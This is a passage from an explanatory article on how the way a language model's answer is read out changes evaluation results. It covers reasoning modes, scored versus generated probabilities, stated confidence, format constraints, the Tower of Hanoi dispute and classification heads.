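|---|---|---|---|---|
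| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 94.8 | 31.7 | 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 55.2 | 91.6 | 56.8 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.2 | 88.1 | 72.9 | 90.1 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 23.1 | 34.1 | 45.0 | 57.9 |
| SWE Verified (repairs to real software) | 73.7 | 79.0 | 73.6 | 80.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 83.0 | 86.2 | 82.9 | 87.5 |

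Turning reasoning off lowers Pro's scores by amounts ranging from about 5 points on MMLU-Pro to more than 60 on competition mathematics. With reasoning off, the smaller model looks clearly better at mathematics than the larger one. These figures probably understate how much answering at once would lower scores, because a model with reasoning off can still show its working in the reply. Software repair takes many rounds of writing in either setting, which may explain its small gap.

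Turning reasoning on can also reverse a conclusion about training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training models, describes a version of Qwen3-14B trained further with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the training appeared to raise accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7% with greedy decoding and reasoning off. With reasoning on, the original model scored 45.8% and the trained one 22.2%. The book attributes most of the apparent gain to the way the software extracted a single answer. The gain was also only five problems, but the reversal is large enough that both results should be reported with their settings.

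Evaluators of commercial models often can't turn reasoning off completely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that the lowest setting for Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro lacks even that setting. In a published comparison of "thinking" and "instant" answers, the model may therefore have done a little reasoning before the "instant" answers too.

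### Predicting what shoppers will do

In all of these tests, the question determines the answer, but a prompt asking whether a shopper will use a coupon contains only clues. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) tested how written reasons affect such predictions. The researchers work at Amity Group, a company that trains language models to simulate customers.

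The tests covered four tasks with recorded outcomes: whether customers of a Southeast Asian grocer used a coupon, whether online shoppers in the region used a voucher, whether US households responded to a grocery campaign, and how customers reacted when a shop dropped a product. The model was Qwen3.5-27B, in its original form or after training on retail data. One trained version learned from 91,700 examples that gave a decision without reasons. Another learned from the same examples and 104,000 more that gave a first-person explanation before the decision.

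All the read-outs used the same facts about the customer and the offer:

- **Scored:** the prompt asks for YES or NO, and the score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO at the first token.
- **Generated:** the model writes two to four sentences of reasoning in the first person, and the researchers then read the same YES-or-NO probability.
- **Verbalised:** the model writes a number from 0 to 100 before any verdict.

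The scored and generated read-outs both use option probabilities, so the difference between them comes from the written reasons, not from a badly placed threshold. Each cell in the table lists the AUC for the scored read-out first, then the AUC for the generated one.

| Version of the model | Southeast Asian coupons | Southeast Asian vouchers | US campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retail training | .591 / .613 | .637 / .612 | .786 / .747 |
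| Decisions from several retail tasks | .697 / .682 | .664 / .580 | not tested |
| Answers from invented customers | .626 / .531 | .664 / .519 | not tested |
| Decisions, some with written reasons | .721 / .584 | .683 / .558 | .790 / .698 |
| Decisions from the US campaign task | not tested | not tested | .808 / .778 |

The scored read-out ranked customers better in 10 of these 11 cells, by .015 to .145 AUC. The headline result of 12 out of 13 includes two more cells of a different kind. One of them is for OpenAI's gpt-5.5, which gives users neither token probabilities nor a way to set the temperature, so the researchers could only compare a number written before the explanation with one written after it. The number written first did better (.824 against .810).

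The other added cell is the dropped-product task, where the scored read-out ranked customers by how likely they were to leave, with an AUC of .766. The generated read-out of the same weights gave all 380 customers the same predicted category. The model also put the probability that a customer would try something at 34% to 43%, when the actual rate was 5.3%. From these two results alone, it would have been reasonable to conclude that the model had learned nothing about these customers.

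The strongest evidence that the written reasons caused the loss comes from a separate experiment on the voucher task, in which two prompts differed only in the order of the decision and the reasons. The AUC was .736 when the decision came first and .649 when the reasons came first.

### How the reasons may have spoiled the ranking

Each task had one feature that predicted the outcome better than the others, such as how often the customer had used coupons before. For the model trained on written reasons, scored predictions on the Southeast Asian coupon task had a rank correlation of .72 with this feature. After the model wrote its reasons, the correlation fell to .31, and only 17% of the explanations mentioned the feature. On the US task, the correlation fell from .79 to .46. For the version trained on the US task, it fell only from .74 to .72, and the model lost 3 AUC points.

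The explanations were also repetitive. The model trained on written reasons used one of its three most common openings in 19% of the explanations for the Southeast Asian coupons and 33% of those for the US campaigns. Most explanations were about being careful with money, whoever the customer was. Near-identical explanations tend to produce near-identical scores, so customers end up tied.

Extreme probabilities, by contrast, were not more common where the loss was larger. The untrained model produced them for 68% of US households after reasoning, more than the trained versions did, but lost only 3.9 points there. Neglect of the best feature and repetition do fit the loss, but Kraisingkorn and colleagues had explanation-by-explanation data for just four cells, so these patterns are only known to be correlated with it.

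The special tags around the reasoning did not cause the loss. On the voucher task, the AUC was .745 with an empty reasoning block and .744 with a neutral one, compared with .748 without a block. Averaging over three sampled explanations recovered only 28% of the loss, so sampling noise explains little of it.

The customer's full history stays in the prompt, and the answer token can still draw on it, so Kraisingkorn and colleagues go too far when they argue that evidence left out of the explanation "cannot be recovered downstream". More likely, the model gives its own explanation too much weight. It writes a plausible reason for one customer's choice, which can differ from the statistic that best predicts many customers' choices. The researchers met a similar problem when they prepared their training data. About half the draft explanations for customers who did not act cited an obstacle that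 was false for that customer, and the researchers had to filter them out.

They also conclude that the gap grows with training on the task and is largest in the version trained to write reasons. The table only partly supports this. The version trained on invented customers' answers had no written reasons in its training data, yet it lost 9.5 and 14.5 points. The untrained model did better with reasons on one task and worse on two.

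The paper's sign test gives a probability of about .003 that a split as uneven as 12 to 1 would arise by chance. For the 10 to 1 split among the directly comparable cells, the probability is about .012. Both calculations assume that the cells are independent, but all of them share a base model and several share the same customers, so the real evidence is weaker. Changing the serving software moved scores by 0.5 to 2.4 points, which is as large as some of the smaller gaps. No other group took part in the study, and all the tasks come from retail.

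Gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data, beat every language-model result wherever the researchers could fit them. On the dropped-product task, the trees reached .838, against .766. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how read-outs differ than about whether to use a language model for these predictions. It also tested only a few sentences in a customer's voice, rather than the long analysis a reasoning model writes.

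### Probabilities that a model states

The version trained on several retail tasks gave much more believable probabilities with the verbalised read-out than with the scored one. In this test, 19.9% of customers used the coupon.

| Read-out | AUC | Brier score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | .697 | .469 | 76% |
| Generated | .682 | .219 | 21% |
| Verbalised | .689 | .149 | 22% |

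The scored read-out ranked customers slightly better, but its probabilities were far too high. This is the miscalibration described earlier, and shifting the probabilities using some labelled customers should correct much of it. Having the model state a number corrected it without any labels. However, the stated numbers were only a little better than answering the average, 19.9%, for every customer, which would get a Brier score of .159.

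Verbalised probabilities did not help everywhere. The version trained on the US campaign task already had good scored probabilities, with a Brier score of .104, and asking it for a number lowered its AUC by 4.6 points. Kraisingkorn and colleagues also asked their trained models what share of customers would leave if a product were dropped. The answers hardly varied from product to product, and the training data had contained no questions of this kind. gpt-5.5's answers to the same questions were about 17 points too optimistic but correlated at .894 with the true shares.

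*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for asking models directly how confident they are. It studied chat models trained on human preferences, a process that can push too much probability onto the preferred answer. Its main measure was expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator groups answers by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and averages the differences. If a model's average confidence in a group of answers is 80% and 60% of them are right, the difference is 0.20.

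| Source of ChatGPT's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers that agreed | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated probability, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Asking for four guesses makes the model consider alternatives before it gives a number. Reasoning before the answer did not improve the stated probabilities. GPT-4 and Claude 2 gave results similar to ChatGPT's, but Claude 1's stated confidence was worse than its sampled confidence on SciQ, and Llama 2 70B's results were inconsistent. Tian and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' token probabilities, so they estimated them from ten samples for the first row. The result therefore shows only that stated confidence can beat a rough estimate of the model's probabilities, not that it can beat the probabilities themselves.

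Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had access to those probabilities and found that the winner depends on where the evaluator reads them. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. Each model wrote an answer and a stated probability that it was right. Kim and Kang then computed the average probability of the same answer's tokens after the bare question and after the prompt that had produced the answer.

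Stated confidence had an AUC of .702 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities had an AUC of .568 after the bare question and .757 after the original prompt. Depending on the prompt, an evaluator could therefore report that either method was better, using the same answers from the same models. Which method was better changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes too large to be noise. Most of the difference came from the instruction in the prompt. A bare question can be answered at many lengths and in many styles, so a short answer can be improbable even when the model has good grounds for it.

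The change barely showed in calibration error, which averaged .309 after the bare question and .308 after the original prompt. But average confidence had risen from 15% to 73%, taking the model from underconfident to overconfident. When the models instead chose a lettered option, the average change in AUC was only .043, and the winner never changed.

The probabilities that models stated in Kim and Kang's study were also unreliable. Kim and Kang gave models answers and asked how likely each was to be right. On average, the models rated a correct answer only 5.6 percentage points higher than a plausible wrong one, and they gave both the same probability in 46% of pairs. On TriviaQA, the models' confidence also rose by 11 points when Kim and Kang replaced one accepted form of a correct answer with the reference form.

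One problem is that models use few of the available numbers when stating their confidence. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found that most stated confidences were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. Stating confidence in words is no more reliable. Models put phrases such as "unlikely" and "probable" in the same order as people do, but *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models assign these phrases higher probabilities. An evaluator who uses a survey of people to convert a model's words into numbers may therefore misread them.

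### Which tasks favour which read-out

Written reasoning helps most when the answer depends on intermediate results. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, compared models at low and high reasoning settings. On its scale of ability, the average gain from the higher setting was 0.81 for reasoning about time, 0.69 for planning and 0.67 for puzzles, but only 0.37 for web search and 0.33 for geography. Every category gained, but a model can't work out a capital city it doesn't know the way it can often work out the answer to a puzzle.

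Training also affects how much a model gains from reasoning. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Gemma-4-31B-IT scored only 0.85 points higher with reasoning than without it on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations. After the developers trained separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions for medicine, the difference between them was 9.61 points. A small gain may mean that the task doesn't need reasoning, or that the model hasn't yet learned to use it there.

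Reading the option probabilities before the model writes any reasoning works best when the evaluator wants a graded judgement that rests on many weak clues. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied models that grade other models' replies from 1 to 9 in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, its written grade is 7 but its average grade is 7.4. The average can separate two replies that would otherwise tie. When the judge writes an explanation before the grade, the probability concentrates on one number and most of this information is lost.

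When Llama 3.1 8B judged replies by average grade, it picked the better one 72.7% of the time if it wrote an explanation first and 79.3% if it didn't. With written grades, dropping the explanation helped less, raising accuracy from 69.6% to 72.2%. Across all the tests that used average grades, judging without an explanation did better in 30 of 40 cases.

However, most of the models did better with an explanation when they had to compare two replies directly and name the better one. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained as a judge, scored 75.4% on one test with an explanation and 33.4% without one. Comparing two long replies takes more steps than grading one, and a small model may be unable to complete them before it produces its first token. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also found that small Qwen 3 models were about 10 points more accurate as judges with reasoning on,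 so neither read-out is consistently better for judging.

For users who need both an accurate ranking and an explanation, Kraisingkorn and colleagues recommend reading the probability first and then having the model write its reasons. The explanation then cannot change the probability, but it may not describe how the model arrived at that probability.

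## Required formats for written answers, from JSON to long lists of moves

The form an answer has to take can lower the score of a model that would have been right in its own words. Software that passes the answer to another program usually needs a fixed format such as JSON, which stores each value under a name, as in {"reasoning": "17 × 3 = 51", "answer": 51}. An evaluator may also ask for a full list, such as every move in the solution to a puzzle.

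### Constrained decoding

An evaluator can ask for a format in the prompt, or enforce it with constrained decoding. At each step, the software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the format, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest:

P′(v | text so far) = P(v | text so far) / Σ P(w | text so far) if v is permitted, and 0 if it is not

The sum runs over the permitted tokens w. Suppose a prompt asks whether 221 is prime, and the format permits only "Yes" or "No".

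| Next token | Probability before masking | Permitted | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let" | 0.90 | no | 0 |
| "Yes" | 0.06 | yes | 0.60 |
| "No" | 0.04 | yes | 0.40 |

The odds of "Yes" against "No" are still 3 to 2, but the model can no longer begin with "Let me look for factors", as it would have done 90% of the time. If it had, it might have found that 221 is 13 × 17. A format with a reasoning field before the answer would have let the model look for factors first.

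Masking also considers only the next token. Suppose the format requires a full stop straight after the word, and the unconstrained model puts one there 10% of the time after "Yes" and 90% of the time after "No". The two valid replies then have original probabilities of 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006 and 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, so "No." accounts for 86% of the valid total. Constrained decoding still produces "Yes." 60% of the time, because it chooses the first word without considering how likely the full stop is to follow. Grammar-aligned decoding methods try to correct this by approximating the probabilities of whole valid replies.

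Geng, Cooper and colleagues report in *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) that constrained decoding is now the dominant way to guarantee a format. Most constrained decoding software uses JSON Schema, a standard way to list the fields a reply must contain and the values they may hold.

### The first results and the objections to them

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with three ways of getting a required format: asking for it in the prompt, using the "JSON mode" that commercial services offer, and letting the model answer freely and then convert its own answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.6% in free text, 87.2% when asked for a format in the prompt and 87.0% in JSON mode. Converting the answer afterwards barely lowered most models' scores. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode sometimes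 raised scores, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

Some of the losses had little to do with JSON itself. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode replies put the answer before the reasoning, so the model answered without reasoning first. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.0% to 23.4% when the request for JSON also specified the fields, but about 60% of its JSON replies had errors that stopped the software from reading them. Those errors could account for most of the drop, though Tam and colleagues argue that such errors do not explain the overall pattern, since Gemini 1.5 Flash made almost none and still lost accuracy in some formats.

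In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected to Tam and colleagues' prompts and scoring. Kurt works for .txt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software. One JSON-mode prompt told the model "You must use the tool" without mentioning JSON, the required fields or any particular tool. Tam and colleagues also used a second language model, which they called a "perfect text parser", to extract the answers. Kurt rescored one set of their recorded free-text replies from Llama 3 8B. The score was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the second language model, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns.

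With a better prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 77% on the last-letter task when Kurt enforced JSON and 73% when he used the same prompt without enforcement. The task has 150 questions, so the difference is about six answers. Both conditions requested JSON, so the comparison measures the effect of enforcing the format, but not any loss of accuracy from requesting it.

### Separating the request from the decoder

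Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately in *The Format Tax*. They define the format tax as accuracy in free text minus accuracy in the required format. For each question, they compared a free-text reply, a reply to a prompt that requested a format, and a reply to the same prompt with constrained decoding switched on. A drop in accuracy between the first two comes from the request, and any further drop comes from the decoder.

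They tested ten models on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), requiring answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over the three tests and four formats.

| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
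| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models are open, and they give 144 combinations of model, test, format and decoder setting. Accuracy differed significantly from free-text accuracy in 76 of these, and 72 of those differences were losses. Chance alone would produce about seven significant differences, split between gains and losses. The losses were most common in mathematics (40 of 48 combinations) and rare in science, where the test has only 198 questions, so small effects are hard to detect.

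Lee and colleagues looked for the source of the effect in 72 combinations of open model, test and format. The effect appeared in 39 of them. The request for a format was enough to produce it in 36 of these, and the decoder alone produced it in the other three. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and the decoder lowered it by another 1.6. Enforcing the format raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 57.3% without enforcement and 55.7% with it. Accuracy in free text was 61.5%.

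Some decoder effects are larger than these averages. Enforcing JSON in mathematics roughly doubled SmolLM3's loss, from 11.9 to 22.8 points, and Qwen3-32B's, from 6.8 to 12.7. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when the software enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". It scored 29.5%, compared with 86.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, on the same XML prompt. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training for structured output covered JSON and did not carry over to other formats.

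Kurt's complaint about scoring applied here too. The researchers first scored the mathematics replies with fixed extraction rules, which missed correct answers wrapped in unfamiliar markup, and the average tax was 10.1 points. When they had a language model judge whether each answer was mathematically equivalent to the right one, the tax fell to 6.6 points, so about a third of the original figure came from the scoring.

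### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

A format request tends to shorten the model's working. Among about 110,000 pairs of replies from the open models, the formatted reply was shorter 71% of the time, and the median reduction across all pairs was 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the format had shortened or lengthened the reply most. Some answers would have changed even without the format request, since Lee and colleagues drew a single random sample for each reply, but the same pattern held in all six models.

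Moving the reasoning out of the formatted reply improved accuracy, as expected if shortened reasoning is the problem. When the model answered in free text and a second call converted the answer, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 combinations and fell in two. Switching on a separate reasoning passage helped in 43 and hurt in 11. Either method recovered most of the loss on the reasoning tests. Part of the two-call gain may have come from having more tokens available, because each call had its own limit of 8,192. That would also help explain why several models did better with two calls than in free text.

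The benefit of a reasoning passage did not extend to writing. Asking Qwen3-32B for LaTeX lowered a judge's rating of its prose by 6.8 points. The loss was 7.8 points after the researchers removed the markup, so the judge was not just penalizing the markup. Having the model convert a finished draft to LaTeX in a second call reduced the loss to half a point. With a reasoning passage but no second call, the loss was 8.4 points.

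### Why other studies found larger effects or none

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that a required format hurts a model's performance only when the task already takes most of the model's capacity. Fan varied the amount of structure required in answers to 100 difficult mathematics problems. The full schema had separate fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer.

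| Model | Free reasoning | Answer field only | One reasoning field and an answer | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 36.3% |

The full schema lowered all of these models' scores a lot, while a single reasoning field barely lowered them. Prompt length explains only part of the full schema's effect. In a separate set of runs, Haiku scored 88.7% with free reasoning, 80.7% when asked for the same detailed analysis in ordinary prose, and 52.5% with the full schema.

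Much of Haiku's loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, which cut off 49% of its answers under the full schema. When the limit was raised to 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%. None of GPT-4o-mini's replies hit the limit, and raising it barely helped. "Capacity" therefore covers at least two problems, and Fan infers it from scores and reply lengths without measuring it inside the model.

The evidence that requiring JSON also lowers the strongest models' accuracy is weak. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON on 133 competition problems. It got ten problems right only in free text and three only in JSON, a split that chance could easily produce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the full schema in the original run but 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the test later. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the commercial service, not to the format. However, scores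 in the other conditions stayed stable, so whatever changed affected how much the format lowered accuracy.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-4o. They found that format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight tasks and three formats), each judged at two levels of statistical significance. The five exceptions come from three comparisons. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, while YAML lowered it on a programming task from 83.1% to 79.1% and raised it on the last-letter task from 94.0% to 97.7%. A real effect can still fall short of significance. On a test about running computer systems, GPT-4o's score rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, and the study counts this as no effect. The smaller models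 in the study showed effects in 7 of 24 scenarios.

Most of these results fit the explanation that a required format lowers scores when it crowds out the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues asked for one reasoning field and one answer, on tasks that were often easy for GPT-4o. Fan found little or no loss for GPT-4o with a schema of that size, even on hard problems. Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' study, which used short schemas and allowed 8,192 tokens, but it lost 36 points in Fan's, which used a long schema and allowed a quarter as many tokens.

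Forcing a model to call a software tool is an extreme case. GPT-4o-mini scored 10% on Fan's problems when it could reply only with a tool call, against 60% in free text. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) reports the same problem in a newer model, gpt-5.4-mini. The study made tool use optional because forcing a named tool had compressed the model's reasoning, according to an appendix.

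Differences in training are a likely cause of the accuracy that open models lose even with short schemas. Capacity doesn't explain the loss, because Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B are the same size and scored within six points of each other in free text, yet one lost 5.8 points when a format was requested and the other lost 0.9. Training might also explain why three of the four commercial models lost nothing when the format was only requested.

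### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Requiring a long answer can have a much larger effect than requiring JSON. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player must move a stack of n discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The player moves the top n − 1 discs out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top. Each added disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255, and fifteen take 32,767.

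In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to list every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens. Claude solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time, but models began to fail at around eight discs, and their accuracy soon fell to zero. Near that point, they also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, leaving most of their token allowance unused. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack reasoning skills that generalise. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, cited the results as evidence that such models cannot reason reliably beyond what resembles their training data.

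In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the test measured the ability to write out moves. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for 12 discs but not 13. In a replication that Lawsen cites, models cut the list short, and one wrote that it had stopped "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

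The token limit cannot explain failures at eight or nine discs, where the list needs only 2,500 to 5,100 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that scores collapse well before the limit. The program test was also small, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. Writing it shows that a model can state the method, but not that it can carry the method out.

Small errors offer another explanation for the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with probability

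P(success) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

With p = 0.99, the formula gives 73% for five discs, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't require a sudden change in how the model reasons. But in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) treat an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching and expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually, although they give the same formula. The formula is still too simple. It assumes a constant error rate, which would put the first mistake at about the same place with ten discs as with 12, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with ten discs and before move 50 with 12.

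### Planning and carrying out a plan

Re-tests have tried to separate the length of the answer from the difficulty of the steps. The Decoder describes a Spanish study that split the puzzle into smaller parts so that models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro never had to write the whole solution in one reply. This worked with up to seven discs but failed with eight or more, so shortening the replies was not enough to solve the larger puzzles.

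In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) put the best strategy in the prompt, so the model didn't need to plan. They asked for one move at a time in separate calls, each showing only the current position. OpenAI's o4-mini then made errors on at most 8% of attempts at any step, for puzzles of up to 12 discs.

| What the evaluator asks for | What the model has to do | Result on the Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
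| Every move | Find the method and carry it out | Failure from about eight discs |
| Every move, with the method supplied | Carry out the method | Failure at about the same point |
| A program | State the method | Success with 15 discs in a few trials |
| One move, with the method and position supplied | Carry out one step | At most 8% errors per step with up to 12 discs |

The rows come from different models, but together they suggest that the failures were in execution. Supplying the method made no difference, as we would expect if the models already knew it and failed while applying it.

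Voting works well when error rates are this low. If nine independent attempts at a move are each wrong 8% of the time, a majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Voting fails where the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces must swap places, Pushkin and Abbé found a few positions that o4-mini got wrong more than half the time. If nine attempts are each wrong 60% of the time and the wrong attempts all choose the same move, the majority is wrong 73% of the time. Having the model write out the next eight moves before choosing one helped at these positions. With that method, GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 17 pieces a side, which take 323 moves, in 80% of runs.

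Whether such help reveals an ability or supplies one depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Listing thousands of moves is an auxiliary demand, in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, if the evaluator is asking whether a model understands the puzzle. But an evaluator who needs thousands of steps done without a mistake or outside software is testing the ability to produce that list, so a model that can't do it in a single reply has really failed.

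The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning because a simple rule determines each move. River Crossing, another of Shojaee and colleagues' puzzles, requires a search for a safe order to ferry people across a river in. Lawsen pointed out that the versions with six or more pairs of people have no solution, so the models lost marks on impossible questions. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so the length of the answer can't explain that failure. It may reflect weak planning or, as Shojaee and colleagues suggest, a lack of examples on the web.

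Later models plan better. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro consistently finds optimal or nearly optimal solutions to Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle that Shojaee and colleagues also used. Long puzzles were still difficult for models in the spring of 2026. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size. These results do not show how long a list the stronger models released since then can write without a mistake. A model that can run code has less need to write out a long list, since it can produce the 32,767 moves for a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi by running a short program that models could already write in 2025.

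## Classification heads in place of text

A classification head, a small trained layer that scores a fixed set of labels, avoids the problems of written formats because the model doesn't generate any text. Models are often more accurate with a head than with a prompt, but training a head requires labelled examples, and those examples may account for much of the gain.

### From a hidden state to a label

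The simplest head reads the final hidden state h at the last token of the prompt. For each label k, the head has a list of weights w(k), as long as h, and a constant b(k):

s(k) = h · w(k) + b(k)

A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss, −log p(correct label). This loss is 0.11 when the correct label gets a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when it gets 0.1.

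Reading the probabilities of the letters A, B and C uses almost the same formula. In *Our Own Jev*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiply h by the output layer's own lists for the letters, u(A), u(B) and u(C), and apply a softmax to those three scores alone. This adds no weights to the model. The model learned these lists from large amounts of text, in which capital letters often introduce options. The prompt determines what each letter stands for. A new head's weights usually start as random numbers and get their meaning only from the labelled examples, so a head with one output for "positive" and one for "negative" can't sort the same reviews by topic.

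Some heads can handle new labels because they also read a hidden state for each option. A cosine head projects the question's hidden state and each option's hidden state into a smaller space and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

s(option) = scale × cos(W₁ h(question), W₂ h(option))

Training determines the scale and the two projections, W₁ and W₂. The options can change from one question to the next, but the projections may fail on kinds of questions missing from the training data.

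Weng and colleagues at PayPal met this problem while building a system to sort records of AI coding sessions. They trained a similar head from scratch on two yes-or-no questions, using a model with 27 billion weights. When asked which of eight kinds of work a session involved, it scored 14%, against 12.5% for guessing. A model with four billion weights, whose head had earlier training on other decisions, scored 52%. After training on the eight-way question, the larger model scored 69.5% on a different set of sessions. A head's low score is therefore weak evidence that the underlying model lacks an ability.

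### Five read-outs with the same training

Published systems combine different heads with different models and training data, so their scores don't show which part matters. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, Ritvik Rastogi trained five read-outs on one model, Qwen3-0.6B, using the same 15 public sources of English text and the same training recipe. Each run also trained adapters, small sets of extra weights in every layer, so the model's hidden states changed too.

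| Read-out | How it scores an option | New weights in the read-out | Accuracy on familiar sources | Accuracy on five new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Output layer's own list for the letter | none | 81.6% | 79.4% |
| Learned letter | A trained copy of that list | 0.26 million | 81.3% | 76.4% |
| Cosine | Direction of the question's and option's hidden states | 0.53 million | 82.0% | 78.0% |
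| Bilinear | Product of the two hidden states, with a small correction | 1.05 million | 82.0% | 76.5% |
| Joint schema | Several extra layers that compare questions and options | 27.3 million | 81.9% | 76.1% |

On familiar sources, the heads' scores differ by only 0.7 points, although one head has 52 times as many weights as another. Replacing the model with Qwen3-4B and keeping the cosine head raised accuracy by about 4 points on familiar sources, to 85.9%, and by about 11 points on new ones, to 88.9%.

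Rastogi trained each read-out once, so the margins of error don't cover variation between training runs, which can matter. When Weng and colleagues retrained a model with two billion weights on a later release of their data, its score on 111 hard questions rose from 61.3% to 73.0%. Rastogi's tests contain far more questions, but read-outs with similar scores in the table could still change order in a second run.

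The letter read-out's lead on new sources comes from Belebele, a four-option reading test. It scored 76.1% there with capital letters as the answer codes, 72.3% with number words, 67.4% with lowercase letters and 59.3% with symbols. The cosine head, which uses no letters, scored 66.3%. The letter read-out's advantage therefore depends on what the model had learned about capital letters before this training began. The advantage doesn't come from matching Belebele's own option labels, A to D, because replacing those labels with digits changed no read-out's score by more than 0.7 points.

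The learned letter read-out started with the same lists for the letters, but scored only 68.1% on Belebele after training changed them. An evaluator who relied on any of the trained heads would have underestimated the model by 8 to 11 points on Belebele. Weng and colleagues found that training the lists in two small models raised accuracy by about 0.4 points on 7,371 questions, which is within the margin of error.

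### How much of a head's advantage comes from labels

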